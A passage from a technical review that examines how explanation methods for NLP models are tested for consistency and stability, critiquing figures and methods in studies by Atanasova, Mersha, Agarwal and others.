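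Swapping the explanations of A and B exchanges the explanation distances of AC and BC, and of AD and BD. ρ drops only to 0.829, because A and B are so similar that it hardly matters which explanation belongs to which. The other assignments give values as low as −0.71, and only the true assignment reaches 0.886. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or 0.042, which is two and a half times the usual p-value. With four texts, the p-value can't be smaller than this, even if ρ is 1.

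With more texts, there are too many assignments to try every one, so researchers use a random sample. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, which compares brain activity with people's judgements of how similar objects are, uses 10,000 random relabellings for the same reason.

Larger tests have the same problem. The film review dataset that Atanasova and colleagues used has only 199 test reviews, so each review appears about 40 times on average in 4,000 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a ρ of just 0.05 would be about three standard errors above zero, but with so much overlap, it could easily be due to chance.

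The Mantel test can give p-values that are too low when nearby sites in an ecological study resemble each other. A dataset with several reviews of the same film might cause a similar problem.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists were correlating distances in this way more than a decade earlier. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain activity with computational models, but a model's units don't correspond in any obvious way to the measurement points of a brain scan. So they computed a table of distances between all pairs of stimuli, once from the brain and once from the model, and compared the two tables. This works because both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the number of units or measurement points.

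Dataset consistency makes the same kind of comparison, with hidden states in place of the brain and attributions in place of the model. A text has far more hidden-state values than attributions, so one set can't be subtracted from the other, but their tables of distances between texts can be compared.

Rationale consistency lacks this advantage because it subtracts the hidden states of one model directly from those of another. Two LSTMs trained from different seeds may use the same unit for different purposes, so the difference could be large simply because the units are in a different order. This should be less of a problem for copies of BERT that start from the same pretrained weights.

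Researchers also use representational similarity analysis to find out what hidden states encode. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama3-70B sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. The same token could play the role of A in one prompt and B in another. A group of attention heads should produce similar outputs for the same role if it represents roles, or for the same token if it represents tokens. The similarities between outputs matched the roles for one group of heads in the early layers and the tokens for another group in the later layers.

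Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank correlations because there is usually no reason to assume a linear relationship, the same reason Atanasova and colleagues give. They also advise using at least seven stimuli in a test that shuffles labels, and their software requires 20, so the four-text example is too small for such a test.

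They warn, however, that Spearman's ρ can favour crude models that predict many tied distances. In one of their simulations, two models that only sorted the stimuli into categories got a higher ρ than the model that had generated the data. In such cases they prefer a version of Kendall's τ called τ_A. It checks whether both tables put each pair of distances in the same order, then subtracts the share of pairs in opposite order from the share in the same order. Ties count as neither.

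Some explanation methods could benefit from ties in the same way. Suppose a crude method gives A, B and C identical explanations and D a different one. Its explanation distances are 0 for AB, AC and BC, and 1 for the other three pairs. Its ρ is 0.878, almost the same as the 0.886 of the more detailed method in the table. The difference in τ_A is larger, with 0.60 for the crude method and 0.73 for the detailed one. If a method gave all four texts the same explanation, every distance would be tied and ρ would be undefined.

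The noise ceiling described by Nili and colleagues would also carry over. It estimates the highest correlation that even the true model could reach with noisy data. The random sampling in methods such as LIME lowers ρ even if the method is otherwise faithful. Explaining every text twice and correlating the explanation distances from the two runs would give a rough idea of how much sampling noise lowers ρ.

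### Honegger's stability axiom

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, applied rank correlation to explanations two years before dataset consistency, but without hidden states. His master's thesis proposes three axioms for explanation methods:

- Identity: identical inputs must have identical explanations.
- Separability: different inputs must have different explanations.
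- Stability: similar inputs must have similar explanations.

A randomized method such as LIME violates identity unless the user fixes the random seed, which Honegger doesn't accept as a remedy.

For models that predict a number, such as a house price, the stability test uses Spearman's ρ. It takes one house at a time and ranks the others by their distance from it in features and predicted price. It then ranks them by the distance between their explanations and that house's explanation, and correlates the two rankings. The test requires a ρ above 0 for every house, and values closer to 1 are better.

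Computing ρ separately for each input shows where a method goes wrong. In the four-text example, with hidden-state distances replacing input distances, ρ is 1 for A and for B, but only 0.5 for C and for D. The single value of 0.886 hides this difference. Computing ρ separately also prevents one outlier, far from the other texts in both hidden states and explanations, from raising the overall result.

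Honegger's version is weak because it measures how different two inputs are, not how differently the model processes them. He mentions this problem himself when discussing separability. If two credit card transactions differ only in the day's weather, which the fraud detector ignores, they should get the same explanation, but the axiom requires different ones. He deals with this by assuming that the model has no more degrees of freedom than it needs. Hidden states reduce the need for that assumption because they can show that a model has discarded a feature, at least in the layers after it has done so.

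For classifiers, Honegger replaces the rank correlation with a clustering test. He sorts the explanations into as many clusters as there are labels and requires inputs with the same predicted label to end up in the same cluster. This is a strong form of Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction assumption, since it applies even to inputs that share only their label. A method could fail the test even if it correctly explained one fraud by the amount and another by the location.

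### Measuring the distance between explanations

Subtracting one explanation from another is difficult because the words of two different texts don't line up. Suppose a method gives "a sometimes tedious film" the scores (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and gives "frankly a sometimes tedious film" the same scores for the shared words and 0 for "frankly". The two explanations are almost identical, but the extra word shifts every score by one position. Subtracting position by position, with a zero added at the end of the shorter text, therefore gives an average absolute difference of 0.32.

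The opposite error is also possible. If "an often hilarious film" also got the scores (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which could happen with a method whose scores are never negative, its distance from "a sometimes tedious film" would be 0. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem because they replaced words one for one, which kept the positions aligned. Positions rarely align in pairs from an ordinary dataset.

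One alternative is to match words instead of positions, giving a score of 0 to any word that a text doesn't contain. This correctly puts the two "tedious" explanations at a distance of 0. But it also counts "tedious" and "exasperating" as completely different words, so paraphrases look as different as unrelated texts. Matching each word to the closest one in meaning would help, but the result would depend on the model used to measure closeness.

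Another problem is that the average absolute difference depends on the size of the scores. Take three explanations with the scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.08, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.08). The average absolute difference is 0.30 between the first two, which have the same pattern at different strengths, but only about 0.05 between the last two, which highlight different words. Cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, is 0 for the first two and 0.74 for the last two. This is an improvement only if the overall strength of an explanation isn't meant to convey information, such as how confident the model is.

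Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found that comparing the order in which two explanations rank words can fail to show that the explanations are similar, even when both cover the same words. (These ranks are separate from the ranks in Spearman's ρ above, which order pairs of texts.) They applied six methods to the same film review sentence and the same model, a smaller version of BERT. The heat maps looked much alike, and nearly all of them highlighted the word "technically". Yet the average Kendall's τ between the methods was 0.01, about what unrelated rankings would give.

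Two sets of scores for "a sometimes tedious film" show how this happens:

| | a | sometimes | tedious | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Second explanation | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

Both explanations put "tedious" far ahead, and their heat maps would be indistinguishable. But they rank the other three words in reverse order, so three of the six word pairs agree, three disagree, and τ is exactly 0. The average absolute difference is 0.01, which reflects their similarity much better. The problem gets worse in longer texts, because most of the words matter little and their ranking is close to arbitrary. If two explanations of a 20-word text agree on the top word and rank the rest at random, τ will be about 0.1 on average.

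Comparing only the top few words removes most of this noise, but requires choosing how many words to compare. Neely and colleagues note that a rule that works across models, tasks and datasets is difficult to find, and that attempts so far have had mixed results. Rank-biased overlap instead compares whole rankings but gives more weight to agreement near the top.

### Comparing nearest neighbours

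Some measures keep the distance between two explanations but replace the rank correlation over all pairs. One option is to find each text's nearest neighbours by hidden state and again by explanation, then count how many appear in both lists.

In the four-text example, A and B are each other's nearest neighbours by both hidden state and explanation. C's nearest neighbour is B by hidden state but A by explanation, and D's is C by hidden state but A by explanation. The two measures therefore agree on the nearest neighbour for two of the four texts. Chance alone would produce agreement for one text in three on average, so this result is much less impressive than the ρ of 0.886 for the same distances.

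Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared measures of both kinds in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They studied methods that score training documents, rather than input words, by how much they contributed to a model's output. They examined how each method represents the documents, using one measure that covers all documents and another that covers only each document's 25 nearest neighbours. They also correlated the final scores, using Spearman's ρ among other measures.

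Comparing rankings and comparing representations often gave different results. Methods that compare gradients directly had almost no rank correlation with a method that first adjusts the gradients for the curvature of the model's loss, although the underlying representations were very similar. Scores from one kind of method also predicted fairly well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a low rank correlation is not enough to rule out substituting one method for another.

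Part of this gap may be an artefact of averaging. If two methods agree on some outputs and rank the documents in reverse order on the rest, the positive and negative correlations cancel and the average ρ is close to zero. The prediction test still succeeds on the reversed outputs because it fits a new weight for each output, and the weight can be negative.

Tests of faithfulness need to look at neighbours mainly because so few of the pairs are neighbours. Among 1,000 texts, each text belongs to 999 pairs, only a handful of them with its closest neighbours. An explanation method could get nearly all the neighbours wrong and still reach a high ρ by separating broad groups of texts. The 2,000 high-overlap pairs that Atanasova and colleagues included partly compensate for this, if texts that share many words also have similar hidden states.

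## What the measure found across inputs and across models

Most of the evidence on dataset consistency comes from the 2020 study in which Atanasova and colleagues introduced it. They tested LIME, Shapley sampling, occlusion and three gradient methods: saliency, input times gradient, and guided backpropagation, a form of saliency that discards negative gradients as they pass back through ReLU units. They tested each gradient method with the mean and with the L2 norm, which made nine variants in all. As a baseline, they gave each token a random score.

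They trained three kinds of network: BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters along the text and keeps each filter's strongest response. All three are small by current standards. BERT, the largest, has 110 million parameters. Each network learned three tasks, with five random seeds per task:

- e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A test example has 27 tokens on average.
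- Film reviews, labelled IMDB in the paper's tables, with an average of 835 tokens. BERT accepts at most 512, so it never received the end of a typical review.
- Tweets labelled by sentiment, with an average of 21 tokens.

BERT was the most accurate on every task, with F1 scores of 0.89, 0.86 and 0.78. The LSTM reached only 0.57 on film reviews, where guessing would give about 0.5, so its explanations had little successful reasoning to capture.

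### Dataset consistency

The table gives Spearman's ρ between hidden-state distance and explanation distance for five of the nine combinations of network and task. Each figure comes from the 4,000 pairs of texts described earlier, half of them chosen for high word overlap.

| Explanation method | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, reviews | LSTM, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
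| Random scores | 0.047 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.285 | 0.078 | 0.308 | −0.428 | 0.230 |
| LIME | 0.372 | 0.236 | 0.413 | 0.400 | 0.079 |
| Occlusion | 0.215 | 0.003 | 0.235 | −0.357 | 0.429 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.378 | 0.023 | 0.253 | 0.431 | −0.177 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.027 | −0.043 | 0.260 | 0.427 | −0.168 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.404 | 0.019 | 0.255 | 0.432 | −0.214 |

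Atanasova and colleagues call these correlations low to moderate, which is fair given that the highest in the study is 0.432. For the CNN on tweets, which is not in the table, the correlations for all nine variants fall between −0.102 and 0.041.

On BERT with film reviews, only LIME did better than random scores, and the other eight variants did worse. The random baseline was 0.127, which is not large, but it should be close to 0. Random scores contain no information about the model, so some property of the reviews, perhaps their length, probably affects both the hidden-state distance and the explanation distance.

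The last two columns are harder to explain because the order of the methods is almost reversed, even though the task and the reviews are the same. Guided backpropagation has the highest ρ of any variant for the CNN and the lowest for the LSTM. Occlusion's ρ rises from −0.357 for the CNN to 0.429 for the LSTM. Someone who tested only the CNN would recommend gradient methods and reject occlusion, the opposite of what they would conclude from the LSTM alone.

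On dataset consistency, LIME ranked first in three of the nine combinations of network and task, occlusion in three, guided backpropagation with the L2 norm in two, and input times gradient with the L2 norm in one. LIME also has the highest average, 0.24, even though its random sampling tends to lower ρ, and it beat random scores in eight of the nine combinations. The other variants average between 0.12 and 0.17, and random scores average 0.06. The study's conclusion that gradient methods are best is based on an average over five properties, of which dataset consistency is only one.

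Even so, LIME's average is a poor guide to its result for a particular model and task. Its ρ was 0.413 for BERT on tweets and 0.000 for the CNN on e-SNLI. The model and the task often matter more than the choice of method, so a ranking from this study shouldn't be applied to a new model without testing it there.

Atanasova and colleagues also report that the L2 norm gives higher dataset consistency than the mean. It does so in 18 of the 27 comparisons, with one tie, and many of the differences are tiny.

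### A probable misprint

The two variants of saliency for BERT on e-SNLI score very differently in the table, at 0.378 with the mean and 0.027 with the L2 norm. This difference is probably an error. If it is real, it shows that the reduction rule can matter a great deal.

BERT uses the smooth activation function GELU where other networks use ReLU. Guided backpropagation changes gradients only at ReLU units, so it should have nothing to change on BERT, and its L2 variant should match saliency's. The two have identical scores on the study's other measures for this task: 0.615 for agreement with the words that people highlighted, 38.01 on a test that masks important words, and 0.297 for rationale consistency. They differ only in dataset consistency, at 0.027 and 0.404.

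The averages over all five properties are 0.781 for saliency and 0.782 for guided backpropagation. If one of five nearly identical sets of scores really contained a gap of 0.377, these averages should differ by at least 0.04, so the true value for saliency with the L2 norm is probably close to 0.40.

The reversals between the CNN and the LSTM can't be dismissed in the same way, because they run through several methods at once.

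### Variation between training runs

Atanasova and colleagues give standard deviations over the five seeds for most of their other measures, but only p-values for the two consistency measures. These p-values suggest that the results differed a lot between seeds.

Shapley sampling has a ρ of 0.285 for BERT on e-SNLI, with a p-value of 0.018, but a single correlation of that size over 4,000 pairs would have a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁰. Both published numbers are probably averages over the five networks. If so, at least one copy of BERT had a p-value of 0.018 or higher, which with 4,000 pairs means a ρ within about 0.04 of zero. In that copy, hidden-state similarity had almost no relation to the similarity of Shapley values, despite the average ρ of 0.285.

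Occlusion on the same task has an average ρ of 0.215 and a p-value of 0.096, which points to the same problem. A difference of 0.05 or 0.1 between two methods in the table could easily come from the choice of seeds.

### Comparison with a masking test

The same study includes another test of faithfulness, so we can check whether the two tests' results agree. Atanasova and colleagues masked the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how the network's performance changed. If an explanation method finds the words the network relies on, performance should drop sharply when only a small share of tokens is masked.

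Ranking the nine variants by each test and correlating the two rankings gives the following values of ρ.

| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| CNN | 0.98 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| LSTM | −0.42 | −0.88 | −0.68 |

For the CNN, the two tests agree almost perfectly on e-SNLI (0.98) but put the methods in nearly opposite order on tweets (−0.88). These figures are rough because there are only nine variants and some are nearly duplicates, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. Correcting the probable misprint would raise the first value for BERT to about 0.63.

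The LSTM has a negative value on all three tasks, possibly because of how its hidden-state distance was computed. The distance covers activations from the whole network for BERT and the CNN, but for the LSTM it covers only the output activation that feeds the prediction. Comparing that activation is close to comparing predictions, which the measure was meant to avoid.

LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion all compute their scores from changes in the model's output. Together they take the top three places for dataset consistency on every task with the LSTM, but not on any task with BERT. In a separate test, Atanasova and colleagues found that these three methods also reveal a model's confidence most accurately, which they attribute to the methods' use of output changes. High dataset consistency on the LSTM may therefore mainly show that a method's scores follow the output.

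The masking test isn't fully reliable either. A text with half its words masked is unlike anything in the network's training data, and Atanasova and colleagues cite findings that models can stay confident when only a few nonsensical words remain. When the tests disagree, it isn't clear which result is right. But dataset consistency can't replace the masking test, and a method that does well on one may fail the other.

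### Comparing two models on the same text

Rationale consistency, the companion measure, compares two models on the same text. It accepts different explanations if the models' hidden states also differ, which addresses the objection that different models may reason differently. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, leaves agreement between models out of its definition of consistency for that reason. According to the online catalogue of metrics published by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, high agreement isn't always a good sign.

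Atanasova and colleagues used five trained networks of each kind and five untrained ones with random weights. The untrained networks can't do the tasks. For example, untrained BERT has an F1 of 0.167 on e-SNLI, the same as a classifier that gives every example the same label.

The results are mostly higher than those for dataset consistency:

| Network and task | Random scores | LIME | Occlusion | Saliency, L2 norm | Input times gradient, mean |
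|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | −0.004 | 0.519 | 0.215 | 0.297 | −0.102 |
| BERT, reviews | −0.035 | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.405 | 0.426 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.003 | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.289 | −0.010 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | −0.003 | 0.790 | 0.730 | 0.819 | 0.136 |
| CNN, reviews | 0.426 | 0.584 | 0.528 | 0.583 | 0.331 |
| CNN, tweets | −0.002 | 0.730 | 0.372 | 0.499 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.004 | 0.700 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0.026 |
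| LSTM, reviews | 0.002 | 0.178 | 0.498 | 0.132 | −0.032 |
| LSTM, tweets | 0.010 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.596 | 0.385 |

The CNN reaches 0.819 on e-SNLI with both saliency and guided backpropagation, while BERT reaches at most 0.519, with LIME. Atanasova and colleagues expected LIME to do well because it fits a model to the network's behaviour. Based on all five properties, they suggest that explanation methods work less well on large, complex networks than on simple ones.

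Rationale consistency is weak evidence for that suggestion. The measure subtracts one model's hidden states from another's, unit by unit. This makes more sense for trained copies of BERT, which start from the same pretrained weights, than for these CNNs, which share only their initial word vectors.

Again, no method is best overall, as Atanasova and colleagues say. The most extreme example is input times gradient with the mean, which ranks last among the nine variants on BERT for e-SNLI and tweets but first for film reviews.

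Occlusion is the best method for the LSTM only on film reviews, the task that the model had barely learned. LIME is slightly ahead on e-SNLI (0.700 against 0.697), and saliency with the mean is well ahead on tweets (0.667 against 0.454). These figures don't support the paper's claim that occlusion is best for the LSTM on all three tasks, or its suggestion, based on that claim, that simple perturbation methods may suit recurrent networks best.

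The two consistency measures can also have opposite signs for the same method, so calling a method consistent requires specifying which measure is meant. For the CNN on film reviews, Shapley sampling has a rationale consistency of 0.537 and a dataset consistency of −0.428. Its explanations tend to differ more where two networks differ more, but within one network they tend to differ less for texts whose hidden states are further apart.

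### What happens when model pairs are pooled

The formula for rationale consistency gives one ρ for each pair of models. Five trained and five untrained networks form 45 pairs. The paper doesn't explain how it gets from these to a single number for each method, though the p-values give some indication.

Atanasova and colleagues seem to have pooled the distances from 9 or 12 pairs of models and computed a single correlation over all of them. The test set has 199 film reviews, and with 199 points, a ρ of 0.426 has a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The p-value printed next to 0.426 for the CNN is 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁶, which would require about 2,400 points, or 12 times 199. The p-values for BERT and the LSTM are consistent with about 1,800 points, or 9 times 199.

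Only ten different pairs consist of two trained networks, so unless some pairs were counted twice, the 12 pairs for the CNN must include untrained networks, as planned.

Pooling different kinds of pairs can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Suppose that two trained networks process three texts, and that a trained and an untrained network process the same three. Ranking all six comparisons from the smallest distance to the largest might give this:

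| Networks compared | Text | Hidden-state rank | Explanation rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both trained | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both trained | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One untrained | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| One untrained | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| One untrained | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 · 12) / 210 = 0.66

Within the first three rows, the squared differences add up to 6, and

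ρ = 1 − (6 · 6) / 24 = −0.5

The last three rows also give −0.5. For either pair of networks, the explanation method does worse than chance at identifying the texts on which they differ most. The pooled 0.66 arises entirely because an untrained network is further from a trained one in both hidden states and explanations.

Real data could produce higher values. If there are k equally common kinds of pair, and both distances separate the kinds completely but are unrelated within each kind, then over many comparisons

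ρ ≈ 1 − 1/k²

Two kinds of pair give 0.75, as in the similar problem with high-overlap texts. Here there could be three kinds: two trained networks, two untrained networks, and one of each. Three kinds would give 0.89, higher than any value in the study. An explanation method could therefore reach 0.819 just by distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones.

There is no evidence that the 0.819 for the CNN arose this way, but it is plausible for gradient methods, because training changes the size of a network's weights and therefore the size of its hidden states and gradients. Distinguishing trained from untrained networks has some value, since an explanation that looked the same for both would be useless. But it is much easier than detecting differences in reasoning between two working networks.

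### The random baseline of 0.426

Random scores have a rationale consistency within 0.04 of zero in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception is the CNN on film reviews, where it is 0.426. This is the strongest warning sign in the results, but Atanasova and colleagues don't discuss it.

Pooling can't fully explain the correlation. If the random scores were drawn in the same way throughout, they should be no further apart for a trained and an untrained network than for two trained ones. Chance is also very unlikely to produce a correlation this large with 199 reviews. As with the baseline of 0.127 for BERT, either something about the reviews affects both distances or the random scores were not independent of the models.

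Differences in review length could explain the pattern. The CNN processed reviews of very different lengths, and its distance is computed from activations across the whole network. BERT's 512-token limit makes many of the reviews equally long, and the LSTM's distance uses only one output activation. On the same reviews, the baseline is −0.035 for BERT and 0.002 for the LSTM.

Random scores reach 0.426 for the CNN on film reviews, so the other figures for that model and dataset should be compared with 0.426 rather than 0. LIME's 0.584 is therefore less impressive than its 0.540 for the LSTM on tweets, where the baseline is 0.010. Two variants, guided backpropagation with the mean (0.373) and input times gradient with the mean (0.331), fall below the baseline. Both would look moderately consistent if the study had left out the random scores.

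Computing the correlation ρ separately for each pair of models would remove the pooling problem. Researchers could then report the average and the spread, and list pairs that include an untrained network separately. A significance test could shuffle the explanations only among texts within the same pair.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) takes similar care with a different correlation, between the overlap of two attribution maps and a quantity called the attribution gap. It covers 35 trained networks, five seeds in each of seven experimental settings, and reports a correlation of −0.76 over all the networks and −0.989 over the averages for the seven settings. The values differ because averaging removes variation between seeds. The paper's permutation test shuffles results only within a seed. Here pooling made the relationship look weaker, so the error from pooling can go in either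 direction.

### Attention weights in place of hidden states

Few studies have reused these measures directly. Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, adapted rationale consistency by replacing hidden states with attention weights. For each text, they averaged the attention weights over all layers in each of two models with the same architecture but different seeds, then measured the distance between the two averages. They correlated this distance with the distance between the two models' explanations, again using Spearman's ρ.

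They tested five transformers, from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge, which they list at 1.5 billion. The texts were again film reviews and tweets, but the IMDB dataset was a different, much larger one, with 50,000 reviews. Their six explanation methods include Grad-CAM, which comes from image recognition and uses gradients to weight a network's internal features, and attention visualisation, which presents the attention weights as the explanation.

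| Explanation method | BERT-base, reviews | BERT-base, tweets | DeBERTa, reviews | DeBERTa, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.9741 | 0.8425 | 0.9895 | 0.9556 |
| SHAP | 0.9368 | 0.8598 | 0.9775 | 0.9324 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.9642 | 0.8901 | 0.9887 | 0.9713 |
| Input times gradient | 0.9447 | 0.7759 | 0.9799 | 0.8596 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.9677 | −0.8556 | −0.9749 | −0.9325 |
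| Attention visualisation | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

(The published table has 0.09324 for SHAP in the last column, but the text gives 0.9324.)

Mersha and colleagues conclude that attention visualisation is extremely consistent and recommend it where stability and reliability matter most. But its score is circular, because the test represents a model's reasoning with the same attention weights that attention visualisation uses as its explanation. Both distances therefore come from the same numbers and will rank the texts in nearly the same order whatever the model is doing. As one would expect from this overlap, attention visualisation scores 0.9999 for all five models on both tasks.

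They describe the result differently, as "identical explanations across all instances and models". That can't be right, because ρ is undefined when all explanations are identical.

The other three tests give mixed results for attention visualisation. It is the most robust of the six methods, meaning its scores change least when the input changes slightly. But for DeBERTa on film reviews, it scores 0.038, the lowest of the six, on a test of how much an explanation changes when the label being explained changes. Attention weights are the same for every label, so they are poorly suited to showing why a model chose "negative" over "positive". For the same model and task, the method also agrees least with human judgements of which words matter, with a score of 0.065.

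Using attention weights as the standard is also a problem because researchers disputed in 2019 whether these weights represent a model's reasoning at all. The test would penalise a method that faithfully describes a computation the attention weights don't reflect.

A weaker form of circularity affects hidden states too. Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the token's embedding, and all later hidden states are computed from the embeddings. Two texts with similar embeddings could get similar explanations partly because of this multiplication. This seems to have made little difference in the 2020 study. For the CNN on film reviews, dataset consistency was 0.428 for input times gradient with the L2 norm and 0.427 for saliency, which doesn't multiply by the embedding.

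The scores for Grad-CAM are also puzzling. A ρ of −0.97 means that explanation distances put the texts in almost exactly the reverse order of attention distances. Mersha and colleagues interpret the scores as a sign of variability and instability, but an unstable method would score close to 0, not show such a regular relationship. The negative sign may come from mixing two measures. The paper allows either cosine similarity or Euclidean distance as the distance measure, and cosine similarity is high when two vectors are close, so using one for attention and the other for explanations would turn a positive correlation into a negative one. A shared influence such as text length could also produce a negative correlation if it affected the two distances in opposite directions.

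The other methods' scores are suspiciously high. In the 2020 study, LIME had a rationale consistency of 0.269 for BERT on film reviews, but here it has 0.974 for the same architecture on a similar task. LIME's random sampling adds noise to every explanation, so distances between its explanations seem unlikely to follow attention distances this closely unless something else drives both. Mersha and colleagues report no random baseline, which would have helped to test this. If random scores had also reached 0.9 on these reviews, the results would not be evidence about the explanation methods.

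Their scores also rise with model size for LIME, SHAP, relevance propagation and input times gradient, on both tasks. This is the opposite of what Atanasova and colleagues suggested about complex networks. The two results can't be compared directly, because one study compares hidden states and the other compares attention weights.

The published figures also seem to contain errors. Mersha and colleagues combine their four metrics into one score, weighting each by a quarter. For Grad-CAM on DeBERTa with film reviews, their formula gives 0.25, but their table has 0.70. Consistency is one of the four metrics, so the circular consistency score of 0.9999 adds about 0.25 to every combined score for attention visualisation. That is almost half of the method's total of 0.58 for TinyBERT on film reviews.

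*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, a shorter follow-up by Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), reports the same consistency scores for LIME, SHAP, relevance propagation and attention visualisation to the last digit, including the misprinted 0.09324, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. It replaces Grad-CAM and input times gradient with integrated gradients, whose scores range from 0.88 to 0.96 on film reviews and from 0.75 to 0.86 on tweets. It still has no random baseline.

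## Tests with small changes to the input

Two unrelated texts differ in length, topic and wording, and any of these can affect both hidden-state distance and explanation distance. Comparing an input with a slightly altered copy keeps these differences small. The model should give both the same label, and the test measures how much the explanation changes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input and took the largest value they could find near each input:

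L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The local Lipschitz constant at an input x is the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, where e(x) is the explanation for x and x′ is any other input within a small distance of x. If the constant is 5, moving from x to a nearby input changes the explanation by at most five times as much as the input changed. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the constant only to compare explanation methods.

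Finding the maximum requires a search, which was limited to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. In one example, a network labelled a photograph "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. It gave the same label, with probability 0.7307, to an altered copy that looked identical to a person, but the two saliency maps were very different.

Perturbation methods such as LIME have been found to be less stable than gradient methods. Random sampling may be part of the reason. Suppose it makes two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.02. The ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is then at least about 0.2 for an input change of 0.1, but about 20 for a change of 0.001, even if the model treats all these inputs alike.

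### Dividing by the change in the hidden state

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left open whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) showed that models that are smooth near an input tend to have stable explanations there, so an unstable explanation may come from the model rather than the explanation method. *ExSum* (2022) gives the simple example of a decision tree that sends inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, where it may use entirely different features.

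Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected to the ratio because a faithful explanation should change if the model reaches the same label by a different internal path. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane and moved one point slightly in many directions. The label never changed, but some of the moved points had hidden states far from the original's and close to those of the other class.

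They therefore proposed three measures, which share a numerator:

- Relative input stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- Relative representation stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖
- Relative output stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Here h(x) is the hidden state and z(x) is the vector of logits, the output scores before softmax. The maximum is over nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and the denominator has a small minimum value to prevent division by zero. Despite the names, a high value means the explanation is unstable.

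Suppose the input changes by 2%, the explanation by 30% and the hidden state by 60%. Relative input stability is 15, which makes the explanation look unstable. Relative representation stability is only 0.5, because the explanation changed less than the hidden state did. If the hidden state had also changed by only 2%, both values would be 15, and the explanation method, rather than the model, would be the more likely source of the instability.

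*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), a companion paper to the 2018 study, had already divided the change in the explanation by the change in an internal representation, the network's learned concepts. It did this only for networks designed to use such concepts.

An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, the same percentage as one that rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If we divide each feature's change by its original attribution, as the formulas suggest, noise in features that hardly matter can dominate the result.

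### How the input and representation measures are related

A layer's Lipschitz constant L₁ limits how much the hidden state can change for a given change in the input:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₁ · ‖x − x′‖

An explanation that changes a lot relative to the input must therefore also change a lot relative to the hidden state, unless L₁ is large. Writing RIS and RRS for relative input and representation stability, this gives

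RIS ≤ L₁ · (‖x‖ / ‖h(x)‖) · RRS

Agarwal and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as ‖h(x)‖ / ‖x‖, although the preceding line of their proof leads to the version above. For example, a layer that halves a single number has an L₁ of 0.5 and turns an input of 1 into a hidden state of 0.5. The input and the hidden state always change by the same percentage, so RIS equals RRS. The corrected factor, 0.5 · (1 / 0.5) = 1, is consistent with this, but the printed factor is 0.25, which would make RIS at most a quarter of RRS. Their proof also replaces the norm of the percentage changes with a ratio of two norms, which is equal to it for a single number but not in general.

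The bound holds in only one direction. If a change to the input barely affects the hidden state but alters the explanation, RIS can be low while RRS is high, so RRS reveals a fault that RIS does not.

### Why SmoothGrad came out as most stable

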